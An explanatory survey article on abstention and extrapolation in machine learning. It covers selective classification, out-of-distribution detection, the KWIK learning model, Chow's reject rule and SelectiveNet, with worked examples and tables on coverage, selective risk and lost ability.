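# Does teaching a model to know the limits of its knowledge cost it generalization?

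## Abstaining, extrapolating, and how to measure what one costs the other

A machine-learning model learns from a finite set of examples, and people then use it on inputs outside that set. It extrapolates when it gives right answers on inputs that differ from its training data. It abstains when it returns no answer, or "I don't know", instead of a prediction. Users want both, because extrapolation makes a model useful in situations its makers did not foresee, and abstaining where it would have been wrong makes it safer to rely on. People suspect that the two compete because both concern unfamiliar inputs.

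In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) describe recognizing known classes under new conditions and declining to label unknown ones as "seemingly conflicting" goals. In their road-scene example, an image classifier trained on photographs from sunny days is shown a car in snow and a deer. The snow changes the pixels but the label "car" still applies, which researchers call covariate shift. The deer belongs to none of the classifier's classes, which they call semantic shift. A good system labels the car and declines to label the deer, but both pictures look unlike the training set. A classifier that declines whatever looks unfamiliar will decline the car too, while one that ignores unfamiliarity may call the deer a car.

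Unfamiliarity is a poor guide in any case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the two usual ways of measuring it: how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, and how uncertain the classifier is among its known labels. Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what sets an airplane apart from both, so it can label an airplane "dog" with high confidence. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the feature distance separated known from unknown images barely better than chance.

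### Three research fields and their tests

Selective classification lets an ordinary classifier decline to answer. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f labels every input and g determines whether to release the label. In practice, g compares a confidence score with a threshold. The simplest score is the highest probability the network assigns to any class. The test images normally come from the same source as the training images and all belong to known classes, so an error means choosing the wrong known class.

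Open-set recognition leaves some of a dataset's classes out of training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a classifier trained on six of the ten handwritten digits and tested on all ten. The classifier has to name the six correctly and flag the other four as unknown. The known and unknown images share a style and differ only in class.

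Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs from a different distribution, in practice mostly inputs with semantic shift. To test it, experimenters treat every class of one dataset as known and take the unknown images from other datasets. For example, the known set might be CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and the unknown set might be photographs of house numbers. Yang and colleagues regard this as the same problem as open-set recognition, but with different testing conventions, though OOD detection also permits training on extra outlier images, which open-set researchers discourage. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) point out in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that changing datasets often changes the style of the pictures as well as their classes, so a high detection score may reflect either change.

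The fields also measure success differently. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) observe that selective classification researchers evaluate a confidence score by how well it predicts the classifier's mistakes, while OOD detection researchers evaluate it by how well it identifies outliers, whether or not the classifier was right. Under the second scheme, accepting a known image improves a detector's score even if the classifier gets that image wrong.

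Benchmarks have handled the snowy car even less well. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022), earlier ones either left out covariate-shifted images or counted them as out-of-distribution, which rewarded detectors for rejecting the car. The paper counted such images as known instead. Reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did the same at larger scale and found that this significantly challenged every current approach.

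Even a test with both kinds of shift can miss mistaken rejections. Bai and colleagues define three measures: accuracy on ordinary images, accuracy on covariate-shifted images, and the share of unknown objects that the detector accepts. Both accuracies use the classifier's best label, whether or not the detector would accept the image. If the classifier labels a snowy car correctly and the detector then rejects it, the rejection doesn't affect any of the three measures.

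The idea of a known class mostly doesn't apply to language models. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer and separates three grounds for it: the question has no answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values. Only the second ground bears on extrapolation. The measures of selective classification apply to it directly, since they need only counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

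### When answering pays

Suppose a model faces N inputs, answers C of them correctly and E wrongly, and abstains on the rest. Then

coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A model that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined risk. As the confidence threshold rises, coverage falls, and if the confidence score is informative, risk falls too. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the trade-off curve for that model and score.

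Where on the curve should a model operate? Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace the classical answer to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 set one cost for an error and another for a rejection and looked for the policy with the lowest expected total. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts an equivalent rule in the form of exam instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner announces. If the chance of being right is p, then

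expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when this quantity is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t.

The penalty rises steeply with t, from 1 point at t = 0.5 to 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper lists 2 for the middle case, but 0.75/0.25 is 3.) At t = 0 there is no penalty, so guessing always raises the expected score, as on most graded exams. Other point schemes also produce a threshold. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers a language model 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then yields 2p − 1 on average, which is more than 0.4 when p exceeds 0.7.

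Chow's model requires someone to specify a cost, which is awkward when an error means a collision and a rejection means a moment's delay. One could instead fix a maximum risk and seek the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of policy, which makes the best available prediction and releases it when its expected loss is below a threshold. The formulations differ only in how they set the threshold. The policy doesn't need exact probabilities, only a ranking of inputs from safest to riskiest and a cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which, with a probability threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

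Chow's rule also helps with a disagreement over whether a model should classify a car in snow. Wang and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learned to recognize cars by day, and want an alert at night because its accuracy could be expected to drop, even though the categories are familiar. Yang and colleagues note that a medical classifier may need to reject any image that departs from its training data. Both proposals conflict with a policy of answering under covariate shift and declining under semantic shift. No known label is right for the deer, so declining is correct at every t. The snowy car does have a right label, and the chance of finding it may be 0.95 or 0.4, depending on the snow and the model. Whether to answer depends on that chance and on how harmful an error would be. Answering is the correct decision more often for a model that extrapolates better.

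### A thousand novel questions

If a model must answer 1,000 questions unlike those in its training data, and its best guess is right on 600, its forced-answer accuracy is 60%. If it can instead abstain below some confidence threshold, it might answer 700 of them, 560 correctly and 140 wrongly. Coverage is then 70% and selective risk is 140/700, or 20%. Abstaining on the other 300 withholds 40 correct guesses and avoids 260 errors.

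Whether abstaining was worthwhile depends on t. With a penalty of 1 point, answering everything scores 600 − 400 = 200, while the selective model scores 560 − 140 = 420. With a penalty of 9 points, the selective model scores 560 − 1,260 = −700, so abstaining on every question would have been better. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that a model gains by answering, on average, only if the accuracy of the answers it gives exceeds t. The selective model's accuracy on the questions it answers is 80%.

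A perfect confidence ranking would place all 600 right guesses above all 400 wrong ones, so a threshold that releases 700 answers would withhold no right ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) expresses this ideal as an upper bound on accuracy. For a model with forced-answer accuracy a, the bound at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. In the example, the bound at 70% coverage is 600/700, or about 86%, while the model achieved 80%.

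No real model can be expected to reach the bound. If a model has a 40% chance of being right on each of a hundred questions and t is 0.5, it declines all of them under Chow's rule and withholds about 40 right answers. This loss results from genuine uncertainty, and only more information about the questions could prevent it. Withheld right answers therefore measure the loss from caution, and some of that loss may be worth accepting.

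Lost ability is a different harm. Suppose developers train the model to abstain, and when it must then answer all 1,000 questions, it gets only 550 right, 50 fewer than before. Changing the threshold won't recover those answers. The 50 is a net loss, so the model may have lost 70 right answers and gained 20, which only a question-by-question comparison would show. The two harms can occur together. Wen and colleagues report work by Brahman and colleagues in which fully fine-tuned language models refused too often and also lost general capabilities.

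If abstentions count as failures, a drop in accuracy does not show which of these harms occurred. The table shows three hypothetical results of training the original model to abstain.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when it must answer everything | 600 | 550 | 540 |
| Right answers given | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong answers given | 100 | 100 | 100 |
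| Right answers withheld | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Errors avoided | 300 | 350 | 360 |

Each model's accuracy has fallen from 60% to 54%, and each has 64% coverage and a selective risk of about 16%. But Model A has lost no knowledge, and a lower threshold would release its 60 missing right answers along with some errors. Model C has lost 60 right answers outright, and a lower threshold would release only errors. Model B's drop comes mostly from lost ability and slightly from excess abstention.

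The same three questions therefore apply to every case in the following sections. How many right answers did the model merely withhold? Did its forced-answer accuracy fall? Did its confidence ranking improve, so that right answers more often receive higher confidence than wrong ones?

Abstention and extrapolation need separate measurements, and experimenters most easily leave out the forced-answer test, which grades the answer a model gives when it cannot abstain. The test is simple for an image classifier, which always has a top label, but a language model that says "I don't know" gives no guess to grade. *I-CALM* addresses this by prompting the model to include a best guess, and its confidence in that guess, in the same response. This method is practical but probably imperfect, because a model may produce a worse guess after declining to answer than it otherwise could, which would make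 withheld answers look like lost ability.

The test must also use unfamiliar inputs, because models with similar accuracy on familiar ones can differ in how well they extrapolate. Bai and colleagues compared two detectors that had almost the same accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits, 97.9% and 97.8%. On corrupted digits, the first fell to 88.1% and the second to 96.5%.

### Moving along a curve and shifting it

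Changing the threshold moves a model along its trade-off curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was about 93.5% accurate when it had to answer for every image. When they set the threshold for an error rate of at most 5% on answered images, the classifier answered for 96% of the test images. With a limit of 1%, it answered for 79%, withholding roughly 16 right answers per 100 images to avoid about 6 errors. The network was the same at both settings, so its ability to extrapolate did not change.

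When the curve shifts, the risk at a given coverage changes. Terven and colleagues provide an unusually clean example because they compared two filters on the same answers. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, produced one answer to each of 2,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The first filter released answers based on the model's own estimate that they were true, and the second used a separate selector trained on 8,000 graded answers. With t at 0.65, the filters released almost the same share of answers, 40.2% and about 41%, but the error rate was 23.0% for the model's own estimate and 16.2% for the selector. Averaged over that setting and a stricter one of 0.85, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, it released about 26 right answers instead of 16, with almost the same number of wrong answers.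 Most of the gain in coverage came at the stricter setting, where the first filter released only two answers.

Since the candidates were identical, the whole improvement came from the ranking. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.779 to 0.852. Terven and colleagues also gave the same 8,000 grades to a method that could only rescale the original score, and this brought no improvement. That agrees with Rabanser and Papernot, who show that rescaling confidence rarely changes the order of answers and so does little to bring a model closer to the bound.

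Ranking scores can mislead when the model has changed. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that damages a classifier may add errors that are easy to detect, and so earn a better ranking score than a method that leaves the classifier intact. Model C in the table is an example. Its ranking at 64% coverage is the best possible, partly because it has fewer right answers to misplace. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all thresholds and penalizes both a weaker classifier and a poor ranking. This measure is sensible for choosing between finished systems. But because it combines classifier quality and ranking quality in one number, finding out whether abstention training reduced a model's ability also requires forced-answer accuracy.

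A better ranking can also carry over to new questions when the threshold does not. Terven and colleagues applied their selector, without readjusting it, to 500 questions from a second dataset, NQ-Open. The ranking score again improved, from 0.648 to 0.787, and the error rate among released answers fell from 63.6% to 43.0%. But that error rate was still far too high for the penalties used, and the system scored slightly worse than one that never answered. Strict grading may explain part of the shortfall, since answers had to match a reference exactly. In a deliberately uneven sample of 150 responses from both datasets, a reviewer accepted 40 that the automatic grader had marked wrong.

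## Learners that are never allowed to be wrong

As the threshold t approaches 1, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit, so a learner should answer only when it is certain. Examples alone can't make it certain about new inputs. The theory therefore assumes that the true labeling rule belongs to a set of candidate rules, or hypotheses, that the learner knows in advance. Each labeled example eliminates the hypotheses that get it wrong, and the remaining hypotheses form the version space.

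The learner can therefore answer when all the surviving hypotheses give a new input the same label, and abstain otherwise. The true rule always survives, so a unanimous answer must be right. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no other error-free policy answers more inputs. If a policy answers an input on which the surviving hypotheses disagree, at least one of them contradicts that answer. That hypothesis fits all the training data, so it could be the true rule, and the answer could be wrong.

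### A threshold and an exception

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, labeled negative below some unknown threshold and positive above it. The learner is given 99 labeled points, drawn uniformly at random. These determine the label of every number below the highest negative example or above the lowest positive one, so the learner abstains only in the gap between those two examples. The 99 points create 100 gaps with an average length of 1%. The gap around the threshold is about twice as long on average, because a long gap is more likely to contain any particular point. The learner therefore abstains on about 2% of inputs.

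If the learner had to answer in the gap, it could place the threshold in the middle and would then be wrong on about 0.5% of all inputs. By abstaining, it gives up about 1.5 right answers per 100 inputs and avoids about 0.5 errors. It can still extrapolate well beyond its examples. If they all fell between 0.3 and 0.7 and included both labels, the learner could label 0.95 with certainty, because every threshold consistent with the examples gives 0.95 the same label.

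Suppose that exactly one of N inputs is positive. A negative example rules out only that input, so a learner that may not err has to abstain on every new input until it finds the positive one or has only one candidate left. This can take N − 1 abstentions, while a learner that always guesses "negative" errs at most once. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give this example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, with strings of n bits as inputs, so that N = 2ⁿ. With 20 bits, the cautious learner may abstain 1,048,575 times, and if the positive string comes last, "negative" would have been the right answer each time.

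Both cautious learners follow the same policy, but the one in the threshold problem rarely withholds an answer, while the one in the exception problem withholds nearly all of them. One example in the threshold problem can settle the labels of many other inputs, whereas a negative example in the exception problem settles only its own label. How often a learner must withhold answers to avoid ever being wrong depends on how strongly its prior assumptions tie unseen inputs to seen ones.

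### Counting abstentions against mistakes

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduces KWIK, a model of learning built around this requirement. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then observes the right answer, possibly with noise. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a preset limit. The aim is to bound the number of times the learner says "I don't know".

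For a finite set H of hypotheses and noise-free answers, the agreement policy abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It abstains only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so each revealed label eliminates at least one of them. A guesser can instead follow the majority of the remaining hypotheses, a method called the halving algorithm. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the guesser makes at most log₂|H| mistakes.

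Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate the model with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from the list of those present whether a fight will break out. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the cautious learner abstains at most 89 times, while the halving algorithm makes at most 6 mistakes. A learner that didn't use the structure of the problem might have to see all 1,024 possible groups.

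A KWIK learner can always become a guesser by replacing each abstention with a guess, and it will make no more mistakes than it previously made abstentions. Converting a guesser into a KWIK learner can require far more abstentions than the guesser made mistakes. For rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once, a guesser needs at most n + 1 mistakes with n variables, but a KWIK learner may need a number of abstentions that grows like 2 to the power n/2.

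Permitting even one mistake changes the picture. The learner of Sayedi and colleagues counts the survivors on the minority side of each disagreement. If there are fewer than √|H|, it answers with the majority. A mistake then leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and the agreement policy can finish the job. If the minority is larger, the learner abstains, and the revealed label eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, which can happen at most √|H| times. The total is at most 2√|H| abstentions, and adjusting the cutoff along the way reduces it to about √(2|H|). With k permitted mistakes, the bound is (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a million hypotheses, the guarantees are:

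| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that most of the cost comes from insisting on no mistakes at all.

Recognizing ignorance can also improve results, which was the original motivation for KWIK. Li, Littman and Walsh describe an agent that repeatedly travels to a goal by one of three routes and wants the route with the lowest cost. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known numbers that describe it, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13. An ordinary regression can fit these data with weights that predict a cost of 14 for both other routes, so the agent never tries them, although the top route costs 12.

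A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from the data. The bottom route has an unfamiliar stretch with the numbers (0, 1, 1). These equal (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), and the agent already knows that stretches of those two kinds cost 3 and 1, so the new stretch must cost 2. The learner can't derive the cost of the stretch (0, 0, 1) on the top route from earlier ones, so it marks that cost as unknown, and the agent tries the route and finds that it is cheaper. The learner uses the same calculation to extrapolate to the first unseen stretch and to recognize that it should abstain on the second. Although infinitely many weightings are possible, three abstentions are enough to learn the right one.

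### Perfect selective classification

El-Yaniv and Wiener study a gentler setting, in which the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. With |F| hypotheses and m training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the agreement policy achieves

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, coverage is at least 99.3%. The standard bound for a learner that answers everything replaces |F| · ln 2 with ln |F|, and limits its error rate to about 0.08%. As in the KWIK model, the bound on abstentions grows linearly with the number of hypotheses, while the bound on errors grows only logarithmically. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that their coverage bound is nearly tight, using a class of rules that each label exactly one input positive.

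When the hypothesis class is infinite, coverage can be zero. In their example, the hypotheses are straight lines that divide a plane into a positive and a negative side. All inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, with positives on the right arc and negatives on the left. If a new point falls between two training points on the right arc, the bulge allows one line to separate it from all the positive examples without misclassifying any training example, while another line keeps it on their side. Both lines fit the training data but label the new point differently, so the learner abstains. This happens at every new point on either arc, however many examples the learner has seen.

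Yet the problem is easy for a learner that is allowed to make mistakes. The standard bound for infinite classes depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination, which is 3 for lines in a plane. With 95% confidence, any line that classifies 10,000 examples correctly will misclassify at most about 0.7% of inputs. A learner that must be certain therefore withholds over 99% of the answers, even though nearly all of them would be right.

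Assumptions about the distribution can restore coverage. If the inputs come from a fixed number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters in d dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of abstentions shrinks at least as fast as (log m)^(d²)/m, up to factors that don't depend on m. The outermost examples determine where all surviving lines agree. A Gaussian cluster has few outermost points, and most new inputs fall inside them, whereas on the arcs every point is outermost. But the guarantee is weak in practice. With a million examples in three dimensions, the expression is still far above 1, so the bound doesn't rule out abstaining on every input.

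The policy is practical for linear classifiers. The learner adds the new input to its training set, first as a positive and then as a negative, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the two classes. If a line can separate them both times, the learner abstains. Any hypothesis that fits the training data can supply the answers, so if the learner were forced to answer every input, it would be as accurate as an ordinary learner that chose the same hypothesis. The policy therefore withholds some answers without reducing the learner's ability.

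These results assume that some hypothesis in the class is perfect. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop that assumption and aim only to match the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs the learner answers. The share of inputs it rejects again shrinks with more data, at a rate that depends on how much the nearly best hypotheses disagree. The exact method is hard to compute, but in their tests an approximation consistently did better than rejecting inputs close to the decision boundary.

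### Test inputs from a different distribution

The agreement policy still makes no errors when the inputs change, as long as the true rule stays the same. But its coverage may fall to zero, because the surviving rules may disagree on every new input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a learner that limits both errors and needless rejections on arbitrary test inputs. This learner is allowed a small error rate and examines the unlabeled test inputs before choosing which to answer.

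The learner receives n labeled examples from a distribution P and n unlabeled inputs from any other distribution Q. It must give wrong answers on only a small share of inputs from Q and reject only a small share of inputs from P. No useful limit on rejections from Q is possible in general, since Q may have nothing in common with P. But the rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

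Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier h on the labeled examples in the usual way.
2. Look for another hypothesis that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many accepted test inputs, amounting to more than a share ε of the test set.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such hypothesis remains.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. At the end, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test set, because otherwise the true rule would qualify in step 2. Unlike the agreement policy, Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few test inputs.

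With the best choice of ε, both errors and rejections are of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. The rate for ordinary learning is d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate. For lines in a plane and 100,000 examples, their theorem limits rejections on P to about 5.5% and errors on Q to about 11%, with 95% confidence. These limits are loose, but they hold for the two arcs, where the error-free learner answered nothing.

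The learner needs to see the unlabeled test inputs. Suppose the numbers labeled positive form an interval on a line, and all training examples are negative. The interval could lie in any gap between them, and an adversary could put every test input in that gap. A learner that sees the test inputs can reject those in any gap where they pile up. In an experiment with eight handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues simulated an attacker who found one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 nearly identical copies. If the rule for accepting inputs is fixed in advance and accepts the original, it will accept the copies too, but comparing the test set with the training set reveals the cluster.

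In a second experiment, the classifier trained on lowercase letters and the test set also included capitals. The method achieved high accuracy by rejecting mostly the capitals. But a capital A had the same correct label as a lowercase one, so this was covariate shift, and a better extrapolator would have answered. The guarantee limits rejections only for inputs from P, so it doesn't penalize rejecting capitals or reward extrapolating to them. Rejectron trains h before choosing what to reject, so h's accuracy when forced to answer every input is unchanged.

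Later work has extended this approach. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which applies selective prediction to imitation learning, concludes from earlier hardness results that any guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or abstention. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses both. Its learner fits a polynomial to the training data and then chooses which test inputs to answer, and the guarantee covers rules that polynomials can approximate closely from above and below. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects rejecting individual inputs with the cruder option of accepting or rejecting a whole test set.

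### When unfamiliar inputs arrive in a stream

A learner that must respond to each input immediately can't inspect a test set first. If an adversary chooses every input, even the threshold problem becomes hopeless, because the adversary can always pick another number inside the remaining gap. A cautious learner can end up abstaining forever, but a learner that guesses can also err forever, so the problem isn't caused by caution.

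*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a compromise in which an adversary inserts inputs into a stream of random ones. The true rule still determines every label. Mistakes count against the learner on all inputs, but abstentions only on the random, or "clean", ones. The learner never finds out which inputs were clean.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) shows how a learner's mistakes and wrongful abstentions depend on what it knows. If it knows the distribution of the clean inputs, it makes at most d · ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes in T rounds, and on average no more than two wrongful abstentions. If it doesn't know the distribution, and the adversary plans its insertions in advance, the learner can choose a number α from 0 up to 1 and make on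 the order of T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. For every such α, the paper constructs a class on which no learner can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

The method resembles the halving algorithm. The learner calculates how much ambiguity would remain if each label were correct. It bases this on the sets of inputs that the surviving hypotheses could still label in every combination. If both labels would leave more than three quarters of the present ambiguity, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so that a mistake removes at least a quarter of the ambiguity.

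The gap between the two cases is large in long streams. With d = 1 and a trillion inputs, a learner given the clean distribution makes at most 96 mistakes and about two wrongful abstentions. Without it, some classes force an average of at least 976 mistakes and wrongful abstentions combined. The adversary can surround one clean block of risky inputs with many similar blocks of its own, so the learner can't tell which abstentions count as wrongful.

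### Classes that never appeared in training

In OOD detection, unlike in the settings so far, some inputs belong to no known class, and the training data contain no examples of them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask when a detector can approach the best possible performance as its training set grows. The detector must do so for every pairing of known and unknown distributions in some family.

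If the family contains all pairings, this is impossible for any nontrivial class of hypotheses, because known and unknown inputs may overlap and no function can both accept and reject the same image. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, under mild conditions, the task remains unlearnable for hypothesis classes of finite VC dimension, which are learnable in the ordinary setting.

They also identify an exact condition for success when there are only finitely many possible known distributions. For each one, a single hypothesis must come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on known inputs and, simultaneously, on rejecting every unknown distribution in the family. If the class contains no such hypothesis, the learner must fall short on at least one of these tasks. Because the same function classifies and rejects, this conflict could reduce accuracy on known classes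 as well as cause the model to withhold answers, whereas a separate selector on top of an ordinary classifier could only withhold answers.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) suspected that earlier results were pessimistic partly because they required one sample size to work for every distribution. They let the number of examples depend on the distribution instead. Even then, if a share α of test inputs is unknown, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) for every pairing of known and unknown distributions that don't overlap. When 10% of inputs are unknown, that limit is 9%, barely better than the 10% error rate from accepting everything. Their proof, which also refutes a conjecture from the 2022 paper, uses hypotheses that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one, much like the earlier problem with a single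 positive input.

Stronger assumptions make learning possible. Garov and Chaudhuri propose accepting an input only if no possibility consistent with the training data would make it unknown, which is the agreement policy in another form. Suppose unknown inputs always lie farther than some given distance from known ones. The learner can then accept everything within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an unknown input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all known ones. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain these results for different assumptions:

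| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Learnable? | With one sample size for all distributions? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| They lie more than a given distance apart | Yes | If the known region has a size limit |
| They don't overlap, and either density is smooth to a given degree | Yes | If the known region has a size limit |
| They don't overlap, and the known region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
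| As in the previous row, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

Convexity allows the learner to accept anything that lies between its examples. Convexity alone is not enough, for the same reason as in the example of the two arcs. If nearly all known inputs lie on the rim of a disk, the region between any finite number of examples contains almost none of those inputs. Requiring the distribution of inputs to have a density rules out this case.

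Training data contain no unknown inputs, so they can't show that unknown inputs will lie far from known ones. In a network's internal features, the two may lie close together, as the dogs did for the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere, and that different settings need different algorithms.

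## Image classifiers that may decline or meet unknown classes

A deep image classifier has too many possible parameter settings for anyone to check whether all the settings that fit the training data agree on a new image. In practice, it declines when a confidence score is low, which doesn't prove that its other answers are right. The same network usually produces both the score and the label, so training that improves the labels could also improve the score. Experiments since 2017 show that this often happens, though not always.

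### Setting a threshold on a finished network

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The network answers with the class that has the highest p, and that highest value serves as its confidence score.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate on accepted images below a given limit with high probability. Their procedure sorts a set of labeled images by confidence, tries a threshold and counts the errors among the accepted images. From that count it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the limit, the procedure lowers the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Each try halves the remaining range,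 so 13 tries are enough for 5,000 images. Geifman and El-Yaniv allowed a 0.1% chance of failure, and the error rate on separate test images stayed below the limit in every experiment they reported. But the guarantee assumes new images come from the same source as the labeled ones, so it wouldn't cover a car in snow if the labeled images all showed sunny days.

They tested two networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 was the more accurate of the two, and it answered for more images at every limit:

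| Limit on the error rate | Coverage, VGG-16 | Coverage, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 26% |
| 5% | 43% | 49% |
| 10% | 60% | 65% |
| 20% | 82% | 87% |
| 25% | 91% | 96% |

Caution is expensive here. Tightening ResNet-50's limit from 25% to 5% withholds about 26 right answers per 100 images and avoids about 21 errors.

### Training a network to decline

Geifman and El-Yaniv considered this a first step and expected better results from training the classifier and the selector together, which they tried in *SelectiveNet* (2019). They compared the idea to an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students may choose any five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. The comparison also illustrates the danger of lost ability, because the first student would do badly if the examiner later required all ten answers.

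SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head f labels the image, the selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to release the label, and an auxiliary head h also labels every image. Training minimizes

L = α · [r(f, g) + λ · max(0, c − φ)²] + (1 − α) · r(h)

r(f, g) is the prediction head's average loss on the images that g accepts, φ is the coverage and c is the target coverage. Without the squared term, the network could reduce its loss by accepting only a few easy images. The experiments set λ to 32, so coverage five percentage points below the target adds 32 × 0.05² = 0.08 to the bracket. The last term, r(h), is the auxiliary head's loss on all training images. It makes the body learn from images that g rejects. Without it, the network would concentrate on a subset of images before it had learned accurate basic features.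 The auxiliary head is used only during training.

Coverage on new images often missed the target. One network with a target of 75% answered for 80% of images. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset g's threshold using unlabeled images. They then compared SelectiveNet with a softmax threshold on an ordinary network with the same body. On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 2.43%, against 2.89% for the softmax threshold. At 70% coverage the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%, a difference of seven errors in 7,000 answers. The gain was proportionally larger on photographs of cats and dogs, where SelectiveNet cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 0.68% to 0.35%. There was no gain on house numbers at 95% coverage.

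One of their experiments casts doubt on the exam comparison. They trained networks for different coverage targets and tested each one at the other targets too. The network trained for 70% coverage had a 2.65% error rate when it had to answer for 90% of images, still lower than the softmax threshold's. The network trained for 90% coverage did at least as well at 80% coverage as the one trained for 80%. If the gains came from specializing in easier images, they should have shrunk more when the coverage changed.

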